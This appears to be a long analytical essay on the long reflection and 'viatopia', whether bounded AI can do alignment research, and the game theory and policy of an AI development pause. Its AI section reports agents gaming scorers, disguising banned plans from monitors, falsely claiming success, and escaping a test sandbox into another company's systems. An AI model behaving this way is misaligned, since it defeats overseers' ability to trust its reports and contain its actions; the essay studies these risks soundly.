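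Keeping options open has a similar problem, because somebody has to stop people from closing them. A ban on settling other stars would require an authority able to find and stop every ship, and that authority might then refuse to give up its power. MacAskill proposes locking in procedures that allow change, as the Americans did at their constitutional convention in 1787. The comparison helps his case, since later generations amended the Constitution many times. But the convention also protected the slave trade from any federal ban or constitutional amendment until 1808. Procedures reflect the interests of the people who write them, so it matters who those people are.

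It is also unclear how anybody would know they had reached viatopia, because nobody can observe a society's expected value. MacAskill's definition relies on an imaginary observer's probabilities and on a view about which futures are best. He thinks a near-best future is a narrow target. If he is wrong, and ending poverty, disease and tyranny would achieve most of what matters, humanity may already be on course for a near-best future. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about a society and still disagree about whether it was a viatopia. A government could use the idea to compare policies, such as a treaty that expires and one that doesn't, but it couldn't write viatopia into law as an exit condition without choosing a more measurable test.

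## Can a long period of reflection reach a good decision, and when would it end?

MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one form that viatopia could take. The long reflection is an older idea than viatopia, and more specific because it follows Ord's order of safety, then reflection, then action.

### What would each stage settle?

Ord's first stage has to make existential risk low and keep it low, because even a small annual risk adds up. If the chance of catastrophe were one in a million each year, the cumulative chance would be about 1% over 10,000 years and 63% over a million years.

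Ord suggested a reflection lasting centuries or more. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects early interviews in which MacAskill imagined ten billion people debating for 10,000 years, or perhaps a million. He compared this to thinking before choosing a career. If humanity lasts a billion years, 10,000 years is the same share of its lifespan as about seven hours of an 80-year life.

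By the time the reflection starts, people would have reduced the risk of extinction almost to zero and learned to control AI, and they might have ended poverty. They would not yet have decided whether to settle other star systems, or even which method of moral reasoning to trust. MacAskill would let people become more intelligent, knowledgeable and empathetic during the reflection, since these changes are good according to almost any moral view. AIs would contribute arguments and perhaps new kinds of experience, but people would judge what is right, at least at first. He thought it would be reckless to tell an obedient AI to find out what is right and then do it.

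In the last stage, people make the choice. If they still disagreed, MacAskill would accept a compromise in which part of civilisation pursued art and ordinary flourishing while other parts pursued pure bliss.

Waiting does very little harm to humanity's prospects in space. Galaxies are constantly moving out of reach, but Ord estimates in *The precipice* (2020) that the loss is about one part in five billion a year. A delay of 10,000 years would therefore lose one part in 500,000, though people alive during the wait could lose much more.

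### Why a good future might be a small target

A long reflection makes sense only if humanity would probably miss something important without it. As an illustration, MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, supposes that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving the century and that a surviving future would be worth 10% of the best feasible one. Removing all risk of catastrophe would then add 20% × 10%, or 2% of the best feasible value. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 80% × 90%, or 72%, which is 36 times as much.

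The 10% estimate is very uncertain. MacAskill once put it below 1%, then close to 10%, and later between 5% and 10%. His reasons for a low number come from an essay with Moorhouse that describes a "common-sense utopia", where a hundred billion people live happily and freely, with no war and hardly any animal suffering. That world could still fall far short of how good it could be. People might own digital minds that are content but much worse off than they could be. Or people might choose the wrong account of wellbeing and fill the world with bliss but no knowledge or friendship, or the reverse.

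Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest thinking of the future's value as a product of many factors. If there are five and a society scores 80% on each, the product is 33%, well short of the 50% they require for a "mostly-great" future. A society with four perfect scores and one of 10% gets only 10%.

If the factors were averaged instead, the same two societies would score 80% and 82%. Much of the argument therefore depends on whether one serious flaw ruins an otherwise good society. Slavery seems to, but it is less obvious that choosing a slightly inferior kind of happiness would.

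### Would people agree if they thought for long enough?

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) considers two ways people might hit a small target. One is convergence, in which most people with power come to hold the right moral view and act on it because it is right. This requires people who would switch causes if they learned that another was more important. Someone who helps the poor because she cares about them has a good motive, but she might not switch.

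People already agree about a great deal, such as the value of health and wealth. But these are useful for almost any purpose, so the agreement may not last once everyone has plenty of both. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare reflection to walking. Two people who set out from the same spot in slightly different directions are still close together after ten metres but far apart after 100 miles.

Some agreement also comes from pressure. In 1890, while the American government was trying to end polygamy, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against it, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

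Superintelligent advisers could correct errors of fact and logic, but people might still ask them only how to advance views they already hold, much as politicians choose sympathetic advisers. Greater wealth might make people more generous, because most people want only so much for themselves. So far, though, billionaires give away only about $50 billion a year, while their wealth of about $16 trillion would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return.

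Forethought's main argument is a dilemma. If there are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone thinks, they may be so strange that people would refuse to act on them or avoid learning them. If there are none, nothing would lead people to exactly the same view. Even two people who wanted to maximise happiness would still have to agree on what happiness is and which kinds of brain or computer produce the most of it.

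Forethought concludes that widespread convergence is unlikely, which follows if the target is as small as Moorhouse and MacAskill believe. If rough agreement would secure most of what matters, the remaining differences would matter much less, and the case for a very long reflection would be weaker.

### Two views divide a thousand galaxies

The other way is bargaining, which Forethought considers more promising. It requires only a minority to hold the right view, perhaps as few as one person in a million, provided they have something to trade and others keep their promises.

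Suppose traditionalists and utilitarians are dividing 1,000 galaxies, including the Milky Way. The traditionalists want a humane, familiar society close to home, while the utilitarians want as many happy lives as possible, anywhere. Each group rates outcomes from 0 to 100. The traditionalists give the Milky Way 99 points and the other 999 galaxies one point in total. The utilitarians give every galaxy 0.1 points.

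| Arrangement | Traditionalists' score | Utilitarians' score |
|---|---|---|
| Equal power, every galaxy split in half | 50 | 50 |
| Traditionalists take the Milky Way, utilitarians take the rest | 99 | 99.9 |
| Utilitarians have 1% of the power and get 1% of every galaxy | 99 | 1 |
| The same utilitarians give up their share of the Milky Way for 500 other galaxies | 99.5 | 50 |

In the last row, a tiny minority gets half of everything it wants, and the majority is slightly better off too. If both groups wanted every galaxy, one for bliss and the other for wisdom, each would get only 50 unless they could create beings who were both blissful and wise. Two religions that each want the whole universe to worship their own god have little to trade with each other, but either could trade with an environmentalist.

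Superintelligence might help by finding deals and making contracts that nobody can break. But several things could prevent a good bargain:

- **Threats.** Suppose the galaxies have been split in half and the traditionalists demand more. When the utilitarians refuse, the traditionalists fill 50 galaxies' worth of their share with suffering. If the utilitarians think suffering counts ten times as much as happiness, they lose 50 points and end with zero. Forethought admits that it has not studied threats in much depth, and doubts that every group would accept a legal system that reliably prevented them.
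- **Concentrated power.** If one person in a million holds the right view, a world of eight billion people includes about 8,000 of them. A ruling group of ten, chosen at random, would have a one in 100,000 chance of including even one.
- **Early lock-in.** If whoever reaches a galaxy first can keep it for ever, the minority may have nothing left to trade by the time it knows what it wants.

The risk of early lock-in is also a reason not to leave everything except survival until later. MacAskill and Assadi (2026) argue in *Beyond existential risk* that values, institutions and the distribution of power can all become locked in, so people can greatly affect the long-term future in ways other than preventing catastrophe. Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA quotes, argues that leaving moral questions to wise descendants works only if wise people end up in control, and in that case most of the bad futures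 have already been avoided.

### Hanson: who would hold the world still?

Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, objects that irreversible change is normal and often comes from many small choices that happen to point the same way. For instance, if parents began selecting their children's genes, no single family would change humanity, but after a few decades the old population would be extremely hard to restore.

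An authority that wanted to prevent all such changes for centuries would have to interfere in people's lives far more than one that only prevented nuclear wars and pandemics. Hanson thinks it would deserve to be called a "world government". People would also get used to a static world of debate, and many would come to regard it as ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could veto every attempt, and the reflection might go on forever.

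MacAskill can't easily dismiss this because, according to Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism*, he gives establishing a world government as an example of how values could get locked in.

Some defenders reply that a long reflection need not stop every change that would be hard to reverse. It could allow new technologies and customs and forbid only a few steps that nobody could undo even in principle, such as sending self-copying probes to other galaxies. That would meet much of Hanson's objection, because an authority could watch for launches without policing people's attitudes. But the list of forbidden steps would be difficult to keep short. A society of ageless people, for example, might be very hard to reverse, yet it is hard to imagine a government that funds research on Alzheimer's disease while keeping a ban on living past 120 in place for the next thousand years.

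Others accept that a long reflection would be somewhat dystopian but consider extinction or uncontrolled competition worse. That preference is reasonable if those are the alternatives, but it doesn't answer Hanson's worry that the authority would never give up control.

### Stocker: is it possible, and would it be worth it?

Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, doubts that the stages can come in the right order. Eliminating the risk of nuclear war might require a global government or a single dominant power, but whether to create one is the kind of question the reflection is supposed to answer. So is whether to enhance people's intelligence to help them reflect better. *Long reflection*, an encyclopedia-style entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, concludes more generally that reducing risk and keeping options open conflict throughout, so it may not make sense to treat them as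 separate stages.

This is a good objection to a strict sequence, but the conflict is a matter of degree. A treaty that limits nuclear weapons and expires after 30 years closes off far fewer options than a permanent world state, even if it provides less safety.

Stocker also objects that the reflection would be unstable. Over 10,000 years, about 500 generations would have to make sacrifices for people further from them in time than we are from the builders of the pyramids. Whoever broke the agreement and reached the galaxy first might gain enormously, and each group would have more reason to break it if it expected others to do so. Stocker thinks only authoritarian institutions could prevent this. He goes too far in suggesting that everybody would then know the chance of success was zero, because the temptation depends on how likely a defector is to be caught. Still, the agreement would fail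 if even one defector succeeded in any year.

He also questions what the reflection could discover. More thinkers and more time might solve mathematics, but society shapes philosophers' moral views. Aristotle defended slavery in a society that depended on it. If people had reached the long reflection by creating and destroying trillions of conscious AIs, its philosophers might be just as reluctant to condemn the practice.

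Following Isaiah Berlin, Stocker adds that good values may be incompatible. Athens and Sparta each achieved something that the other's institutions ruled out, and no amount of thought would produce a city with the best of both. If so, a period of reflection should aim for a fair division among ways of life instead of a single answer. Forethought's work on bargaining supports a similar conclusion, though Berlin's argument applies within communities as well as between them.

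### Do values improve or just drift?

In the interview *Will MacAskill*, Patel warned that if moral change is a random walk and modern societies have been lucky, another thousand years of it could undo the abolition of slavery and the spread of democracy. MacAskill replied that good arguments also influence what people believe, though he called this "a weak force, unfortunately".

In a simple model with invented numbers, good arguments that influence opinion only weakly can eventually outweigh chance. Suppose that every century good arguments move opinion 0.1 steps towards the truth, while everything else moves it one step in a random direction. After n centuries, the arguments have moved opinion 0.1n steps, and the random movements have typically moved it √n steps. Both effects amount to ten steps after 100 centuries, but after 10,000 centuries the arguments have moved opinion 1,000 steps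 and the random movements 100.

MacAskill's reply therefore supports a very long reflection better than a short one. On these numbers, chance would matter more than the strength of arguments for the first 10,000 years. Ord thinks truth helps an idea spread more when people debate rigorously. If better debate made arguments five times as strong, they would matter as much as chance after 400 years instead of 10,000, so good institutions for debate could matter more than extra time.

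Extra time also carries a risk that the model leaves out. Forethought warns that some ideas might be so infectious that almost anyone who considers them adopts them, and so resistant to change that nobody ever abandons them. If the chance of falling into such a trap were one in 1,000 each century, the cumulative chance would be about 10% over 10,000 years and nearly 100% over a million years.

### Shorter and partial reflection

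Stocker thinks the best reply to his own objections is that the reflection could be much shorter. All human thinking to date amounts to roughly 10^36 operations, and a planet-sized computer could perform 10^42 each second. If computation could answer moral questions, such a machine might finish in days, before anybody had time to defect. Stocker is unconvinced, partly because people would still have to build the computer and could make irreversible mistakes while doing so.

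People would also have to accept the answer that the reflection reached. Forethought expects that each person could one day run billions of simulated reflections, each equivalent to millions of years of thought. But the conclusions might mean as little to them as an argument for online privacy would to a Sumerian priest. Faster computers could shorten the search for good arguments much more than the time people need to absorb them.

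*Viatopia and Buy-In* suggests a partial reflection, in which guardrails could prevent catastrophes while progress continued and society gradually moved towards deeper reflection. It argues that most people are content without getting the most out of even their own lives, so advanced AI could easily satisfy them. That would reduce the pressure to defect, but a few ambitious people might be enough to start a race.

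There is also a fallback if reflection fails completely. Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023) quotes MacAskill as saying that, if lock-in is going to happen anyway, people should push for values that are "open-minded, ecumenical, and morally exploratory". People with such values might keep reflecting after they could no longer change much else.

### How would anyone know when to stop?

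In the early interviews, MacAskill wanted people to reflect for as long as they needed. Somebody would still have to decide when they had reflected long enough, and Stocker asks why people working on a worldwide philosophy project would ever want to stop.

A long reflection might never produce broad agreement, though that seems the natural place to end it. MacAskill hoped that well-informed people who reflected for long enough would converge if there was a correct answer, but Forethought thinks they probably won't. Requiring near-unanimity would also give Hanson's small group its veto. If each of 200 countries independently had a 1% chance of objecting, all of them would agree only 13% of the time. Agreement could also come too easily. If everyone had spent centuries consulting AIs with the same training, a consensus would be poor evidence that they were right.

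A vote could end the reflection even if a few people objected, but the outcome could be bad. A 51% majority might award themselves every galaxy or ban something that only a minority values. Voters might choose a side out of loyalty to their group instead of considering the question. If digital minds could vote, whoever could copy them fastest might win. Requiring a two-thirds majority would protect minorities better, but a higher threshold also makes it easier to block any decision to end the reflection.

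People could instead stop when further thought was no longer worth the risk. Using Ord's figure, another year of reflection is worthwhile if it is expected to improve the future by more than one part in five billion plus that year's risk of catastrophe. If that risk is one in a million, it matters 5,000 times as much as the lost galaxies. This rule identifies what people should measure, but nobody can measure the value of an argument that nobody has thought of yet. A century without new ideas might mean that the work was finished or that the society had stopped tolerating dissent. Philosophers would be best placed to judge when to stop, but their judgment might be biased by a wish to continue the project.

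If the reflection ended on a fixed date, nobody would have to judge when it was finished. But the date could arrive before people were ready, and any group that expected to be stronger afterwards would have a reason to stall. The date would also start a race to claim the stars unless people had agreed in advance on what would happen if they didn't reach a decision. MacAskill once mentioned a possible default, in which each of ten billion people receives an equal share of the universe, perhaps a thousand galaxies, and can then trade. He thought the result would be pretty good but perhaps not the best, because many people might miss the correct moral view if there is one. The shares would also have value only if an authority could still stop the strong from taking them, so the power that Hanson fears would have to continue after the reflection ended.

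## Can bounded AI do the work these plans give it?

Most of the plans give AI a job during the interim phase. Under Plan A, AIs would do most of the alignment research and check on other AIs. davidad wanted AI to write a model of the world and find proofs, and MacAskill wants AI that helps people deliberate. The AI has to be good enough to do these jobs but still weak or confined enough for people to correct it. Several experiments in 2026 tested parts of that combination.

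### Alignment research that a test can score

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports the most encouraging result. AI agents tried to reduce ten well-known failures in small language models, including deception, reward hacking and sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes). For each failure, five copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip and sent it to a separate program for scoring. It could then read the other agents' results and try again.

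A method's score on a test is the share of the gap to 100% that it closes. If training raises a model from 60% to 80%, the method has closed half the gap. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these scores across three to five tests. A method that closed half the gap on two tests and none on a third therefore scored zero overall, which makes it hard to win by training for just one test. The evaluator also disqualified any method that significantly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

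On all ten failures, the leading method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen. The methods the team selected for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The failures became less common but didn't disappear. In two comparisons on sycophancy, the complete system closed 23% of the gap in one and 29% in the other.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety to spend up to eight hours each developing a method. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures that the people worked on, after about six hours on average. The comparison was unfair, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the people never saw a score and couldn't revise their ideas, while the agents' best method was chosen from about 150 attempts. The difference in price is more informative, since an agent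 cost about $4 an hour to run and a researcher $150. Alignment research that depends on trial and error could therefore become very cheap.

A second experiment is closer to Plan A, in which AIs help to align their successors. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. After training on this data, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit, against 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. But the early version had already received some alignment training, and Opus 4.8 is only slightly more capable than Sonnet 5 (158 against 156 on a standard index). An expert-level AI trying to align a superintelligence would face a far larger gap in ability.

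The stricter plans would allow less of this work. *A Narrow Path* would forbid it, because the plan bans using one found system to play a major role in improving another. The MIRI draft would probably allow the training runs on small models, since half an hour on one chip is about 2 × 10^18 FLOP, thousands of times less than the amount that requires permission. Officials could still restrict the research if the same methods made models more capable. Plan A would clearly allow the work.

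### Alignment research that needs judgement

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave the same model a much less definite task. It had to investigate the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One paper was about the personalities that language models adopt and whether developers can control them, a topic close to alignment. The other was about how a model that works with tables of data can detect changes in the data. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running AI models, and further credit for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

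They rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments and repairs to faulty machines, but their judgement was poor. The agent working on personalities planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests, then presented the lack of a result as a finding. Their own AI reviewer rejected every draft, often for the same reasons the human authors later gave, and the agents responded by adding caveats. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, so a larger budget would probably not have helped.

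Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written what they were reading. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. A repeat of one task with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in much the same ways, but Kirgis and colleagues plan further tests with newer models, which may do better.

Since both studies used Opus 4.8, the difference in results probably comes mainly from the task. Chen's agents could use a program to find out within an hour or so whether a method had worked. Kirgis's agents had no way to check whether they had answered the question, and the best judges were people who had spent months on it.

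Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute call these crisp and fuzzy tasks in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026). They argue that the most important task in alignment, judging whether the next AI is safe, is fuzzy. The judgment has to rest on indirect evidence, because releasing the AI to find out could be catastrophic. Physicists believed for decades in an aether that carried light until experiments corrected them, but with a superintelligence the correction could come too late.

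Even if each piece of research is correct, the overall conclusion could be wrong. In a made-up example, a laboratory has three tests for hidden goals, and each misses 10% of dangerous models. If the misses are independent, all three tests will miss only one dangerous model in 1,000. If one AI designed all three with the same blind spot, they could all miss as many as one in ten. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI research to have more of these shared errors than human research, because copies of a model share weights and training. Training on human approval also tends to leave the mistakes that people are least likely to notice.

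This argument holds even if the AI isn't trying to deceive anyone. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating in their agents' work, and the experts quickly saw that the papers were bad. Bowkis's warning applies to later agents whose papers look good.

A pause that caps capability would give alignment research time to catch up, but it wouldn't turn fuzzy tasks into crisp ones. Chen and colleagues note that some failures may appear only when an AI works for days, so each experiment on them will take much longer than half an hour. They worry that alignment will therefore improve more slowly than capability.

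### How far can people rely on AI's proofs?

Proof is a very crisp task, and AI has made remarkable progress at it. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) says they report progress on 372 problems. OpenAI had posed about 4,000, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, so the model reported progress on roughly one in eleven. Nearly all the results came from a single agent answering a single prompt, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*.

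According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*, about 42% of the manuscripts' main results have a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Mathematicians have to check the rest by reading them. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because one contained a sign error and the other two depended on it. It also revised another 14. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

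Human readers are now the bottleneck. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. He considered seven relevant and found that only one had a Lean proof, as Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports. An independent group of mathematicians advised OpenAI on the release, but Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) reports that the group hasn't endorsed the proofs.

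A proof that passes in Lean can still mislead people. Lean checks that a conclusion follows from the definitions in the code, but not that the code matches the accompanying paper. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge later found that the Lean proof and the written proof didn't correspond, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, and OpenAI suggests that its models may have found two different proofs.

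Davidad's Open Agency Architecture would let an AI act only on plans with a proof of safety. Finding such proofs looks like much less of an obstacle than it did in 2022, but stating the right thing to prove is still hard. Experts took about a month to report the Navier–Stokes mismatch, even though the problem is famous and many of them understand it. Nobody has comparable experience with a formal statement that a plan will harm no one. The manuscripts also don't show whether AI can build an accurate model of a power grid, let alone of an economy.

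### Checking treaties and helping people deliberate

There is much less evidence on whether AI could help verify a treaty. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would first have to work out whether a data centre was running existing models or training new ones. To find hidden chips, Scher and colleagues would combine supply-chain records, electricity use, intelligence reports and whistleblowers. AI could plausibly help sort through this information, but nobody seems to have published a realistic test of it as a treaty inspector.

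The closest evidence comes from AIs that monitor other AIs. In Chen's experiment, monitors reviewed every agent's work and confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, the agent resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. In eight, it tried to disguise a banned plan from the reviewer. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported involved cheating. But the 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitors caught, and these agents didn't try hard to hide, whereas a government with a secret laboratory would.

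In the best-known controlled study of AI in deliberation, from 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind trained a language model to mediate between people in Britain who disagreed about political questions. Each member of a small group wrote an opinion. The model then drafted statements that the whole group might accept and revised them after hearing the members' criticisms. More than 5,000 people took part. Participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups tended to be less divided afterwards.

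That is a modest but real advantage, and an AI mediator can serve far more groups than a human one can. But the model didn't check facts, and the participants had little to gain by misrepresenting their views, whereas rival governments would have a lot to gain. The experiment with GPT-4 and conspiracy theories, which Forethought cites, shows that an AI can also change what people believe. Neither study can show whether months of AI advice would make people wiser or just more alike, and that question matters more for a long reflection.

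### Did the agents stay within their bounds?

In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026). The finding comes from an independent investigation rather than OpenAI's own account.

The test environment was meant to hold the agents and failed to, though such an environment may be much less secure than Plan A's guarded data centres. *A Narrow Path* requires that an AI be unable to break out, and these agents would clearly not have met that condition.

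Agents can also break rules without leaving their environment, and how often they do depends heavily on the task. The Next Web describes a Google DeepMind test on 71 unproven mathematical statements in Lean, in which 14% of 100 agents cheated after researchers had told them not to. Bowkis and colleagues cite higher rates for coding tasks that no one could complete honestly. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. This is worrying for automated alignment because nobody knows whether an expert-level AI's methods could align a superintelligence. If they couldn't, an AI told to solve the problem would be in much the same position as those coding models, and its false solution would be harder to spot than Chen's 2.4%.

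### Is there a range that is both safe and useful?

MIRI argues that bounded AI can't do at least the hardest job, aligning a superintelligence. That would take original ideas, long-range planning and a deep understanding of how a mind can deceive its overseers. An AI with those abilities could also build a more capable AI or fool the people checking it. Scher and colleagues therefore want development to stop before AI can automate AI research. They expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only when AI is so capable that humanity couldn't recover from a failure.

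The opposing view is that people can approach the problem in small steps. Bowkis and colleagues outline such a plan, drawing on proposals by the alignment researcher Jan Leike and others. Developers first build agents that can run experiments, and confirm that they aren't scheming. Those agents help test a slightly better generation, which helps test the next, and people hand over more work as the agents improve. No generation has to align anything much more capable than itself. Plan A adds a limit on capability, so that people can stop at expert level for as long as they need.

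If MIRI is right, AI that people can safely contain will keep failing at research that needs judgement, and AI will be able to evade oversight by the time it gains that judgement. If the other side is right, there should be a period in which AI makes real discoveries about alignment while its overseers still catch it when it cheats.

Chen's results support the second view for crisp tasks, where cheap agents did useful work and the monitors caught at least some of the cheating. Kirgis's results fit both views, since neither side claims that agents already have good research judgement. The Hugging Face incident supports MIRI's view, because agents escaped their confinement before anyone had shown that such agents could do open-ended research well. The comparison is rough, because Kirgis and colleagues mostly tested another company's model. Still, Plan A needs useful abilities to arrive before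 dangerous ones, and in 2026 one of the dangerous abilities may have arrived first.

It is harder to tell what the mathematical results imply for bounded AI. They show that AI can reach the frontier of a subject where a computer can check the answers. According to Infobae, some mathematicians also suspect that OpenAI's model chose some of the questions itself, because they doubt anyone at the company would have thought of them. OpenAI hasn't commented. If they are right, the model may have some of the research judgement that Kirgis's agents lacked. But it is also the kind of general system that most of these plans would restrict. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* describes the model behind the September proof as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, the company's most advanced public model.

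Researchers could test the disagreement during an interim phase. As models improved, they could repeat Kirgis's experiment with alignment questions and plant errors in some of the research to see whether the human reviewers found them. If the agents' work became valuable while reviewers still caught nearly all the errors, that would be good evidence that a useful range exists. If reviewers began to miss errors before the work became valuable, MIRI's fears would look much more justified.

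Until then, the cautious approach is to give AI the well-defined tasks and leave judgements about safety to people. AI could still provide a great many cheap experiments and proofs, but alignment research could advance only as fast as people could assess the results. Plan A's billions of AI researchers might therefore accomplish far less in a decade than their number suggests.

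## Will governments start such a pause and keep to it?

If people have to judge the safety of each new AI themselves, an interim phase will last for years, and rival governments will have to restrain themselves throughout. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, Hunt, a Labour member of the House of Lords, takes a hopeful view, arguing that countries could lose control of their own military systems in an arms race, which none of them wants. Whether that risk is enough to make a country hold back depends on what it expects its rivals to do.

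### Two countries and one choice

Suppose two equally matched countries, A and B, can each race to build superintelligence or stop. With invented numbers, today's situation is worth 0, winning the race 50, losing it −50, and a catastrophe that ruins both countries −200. Both governments believe there is a 10% chance of catastrophe if either country races. A's score comes first in each cell.

| Risk of 10% | B stops | B races |
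|---|---|---|
| A stops | 0, 0 | −65, 25 |
| A races | 25, −65 | −20, −20 |

If A races alone, it has a 90% chance of a payoff of 50 and a 10% chance of −200, so its average payoff is 25. B runs the same risk of catastrophe and otherwise loses, so its average payoff is −65. If both race, each wins half the time, so the wins and losses cancel out and only the risk of catastrophe remains.

A does better by racing whether B pauses (25 rather than 0) or races (−20 rather than −65). B reasons the same way, so both race and get −20, although both would have preferred the 0 they would get if both paused.

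Now suppose both governments put the risk at 30%.

| Risk of 30% | B stops | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 0, 0 | −95, −25 |
| A races | −25, −95 | −60, −60 |

Each country now prefers to stop if the other does. But if B races, A still prefers racing (−60) to stopping (−95). The obstacle is now distrust, and A should stop only if it is more than 58% sure that B will stop too. Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, took roughly this position at Davos in 2026 when, according to Hunt, he said he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries did the same.

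With these payoffs, a government is no longer tempted to race alone once it believes the risk is above 20%. But both governments have to believe this for the pause to hold. If A puts the risk at 30% and B at 10%, B will race whatever A does, so A will race too.

A leading country is harder to persuade. Suppose A would win 80% of the time if both countries raced. At a risk of 10%, racing is worth 7 to A, so A would reject even a treaty that nobody could break. A would prefer the treaty only if A estimated the risk at more than about 13%.

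Treaty verification and penalties can remove the incentive to cheat. In the earlier example of two equal countries that put the risk at 10%, suppose inspectors catch a secret project in time with probability v, and the cheating country then incurs a penalty F. Cheating is then worth 25(1 − v) − Fv. To deter it, inspectors need to catch more than half of secret projects if the penalty is 25, or more than a quarter if it is 75. Without a penalty, a country loses nothing by trying to cheat, however good the inspectors are.

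A treaty also has to survive changes of government and technology. One of Plan A's co-authors estimated that it has an even chance of lasting ten years. If the annual risk of collapse stays the same, it has a 25% chance of lasting the 20 years that *A Narrow Path* requires.

### What can inspectors check now?

Very large AI projects are hard to hide, as Miotti explains in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, an article for the magazine Persuasion. The most advanced AI chips come almost exclusively from one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, which depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. The Federation of American Scientists tracked the construction of a large data centre in the United Arab Emirates from 2024 to 2025 using freely available satellite images.

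Satellite images can't show whether the chips in a data centre are training a new model or answering customers' questions. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, wants the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to help lead a consortium that would develop tools to tell the difference. Its proposals include hardware testbeds, prize competitions and a data centre designed to be fully verifiable. Most of these projects have yet to start, so a treaty signed today would still depend on site visits.

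Even good chip monitoring would miss some violations. A country that stole a rival's weights would have a powerful model without a training run for inspectors to find. Wiblin thinks it is entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing weights from American companies.

Outsiders also know little about how far companies have automated their own research. Companies have no legal duty to disclose most of this information, as Fist, Khan and colleagues point out in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a shorter version of the Institute for Progress's report. A regulator would need the information to enforce ControlAI's ban on AIs improving AIs, or to know when to begin the later pause that MacAskill favours.

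Miotti admits that better algorithms and smaller chips could make monitoring impossible within a few years. Governments therefore have a reason to act early, but a treaty that depends on today's supply chain might not keep working for 20 years.

### How far is present policy from the plans?

By late 2026, politicians in Britain and the United States had proposed laws that resemble the first phase of *A Narrow Path*, but neither government had supported them.

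| Measure | Whom it would bind | Status | Closest part of a plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public statement, October 2025 | Nobody | Signed, with no legal force | Phase 0 of *A Narrow Path*, with exit conditions |
| Alex Sobel's bill | Developers and suppliers of computing power in Britain | Introduced on 8 September 2026 without government support | Phase 0, with a duty to seek the treaty of Phase 1 |
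| Sanders and Casar's bill | AI developers in the United States | In committee in November 2026 | A halt like MIRI's, then licensing as in Phase 0 |
| ControlAI's American draft | Anyone developing superintelligence in the United States | Shared with congressional offices | Phase 0 |
| White House Accord | Six companies, voluntarily | Signed on 29 September 2026 | No phase of any plan |
| American and Chinese dialogue | Neither country's AI developers | Talks under way | Preparation for Plan A's agreement |

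ControlAI drafted the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced in the House of Commons. It defines a superintelligence as an AI that can seriously damage national security because it can neutralise or get around the government, armed forces, intelligence services or police. This definition avoids having to measure intelligence. Anyone who tried to build a superintelligence, or recklessly risked doing so, could go to prison for life. A company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater.

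The draft also has a clearer rule on automated AI research than *A Narrow Path*, which relied on the phrase "a major role". It would make such research a crime if an AI influenced the aims or methods without a person approving them before each important stage. Developers could plan their work around that rule, but an engineer who approved everything without reading it might also comply.

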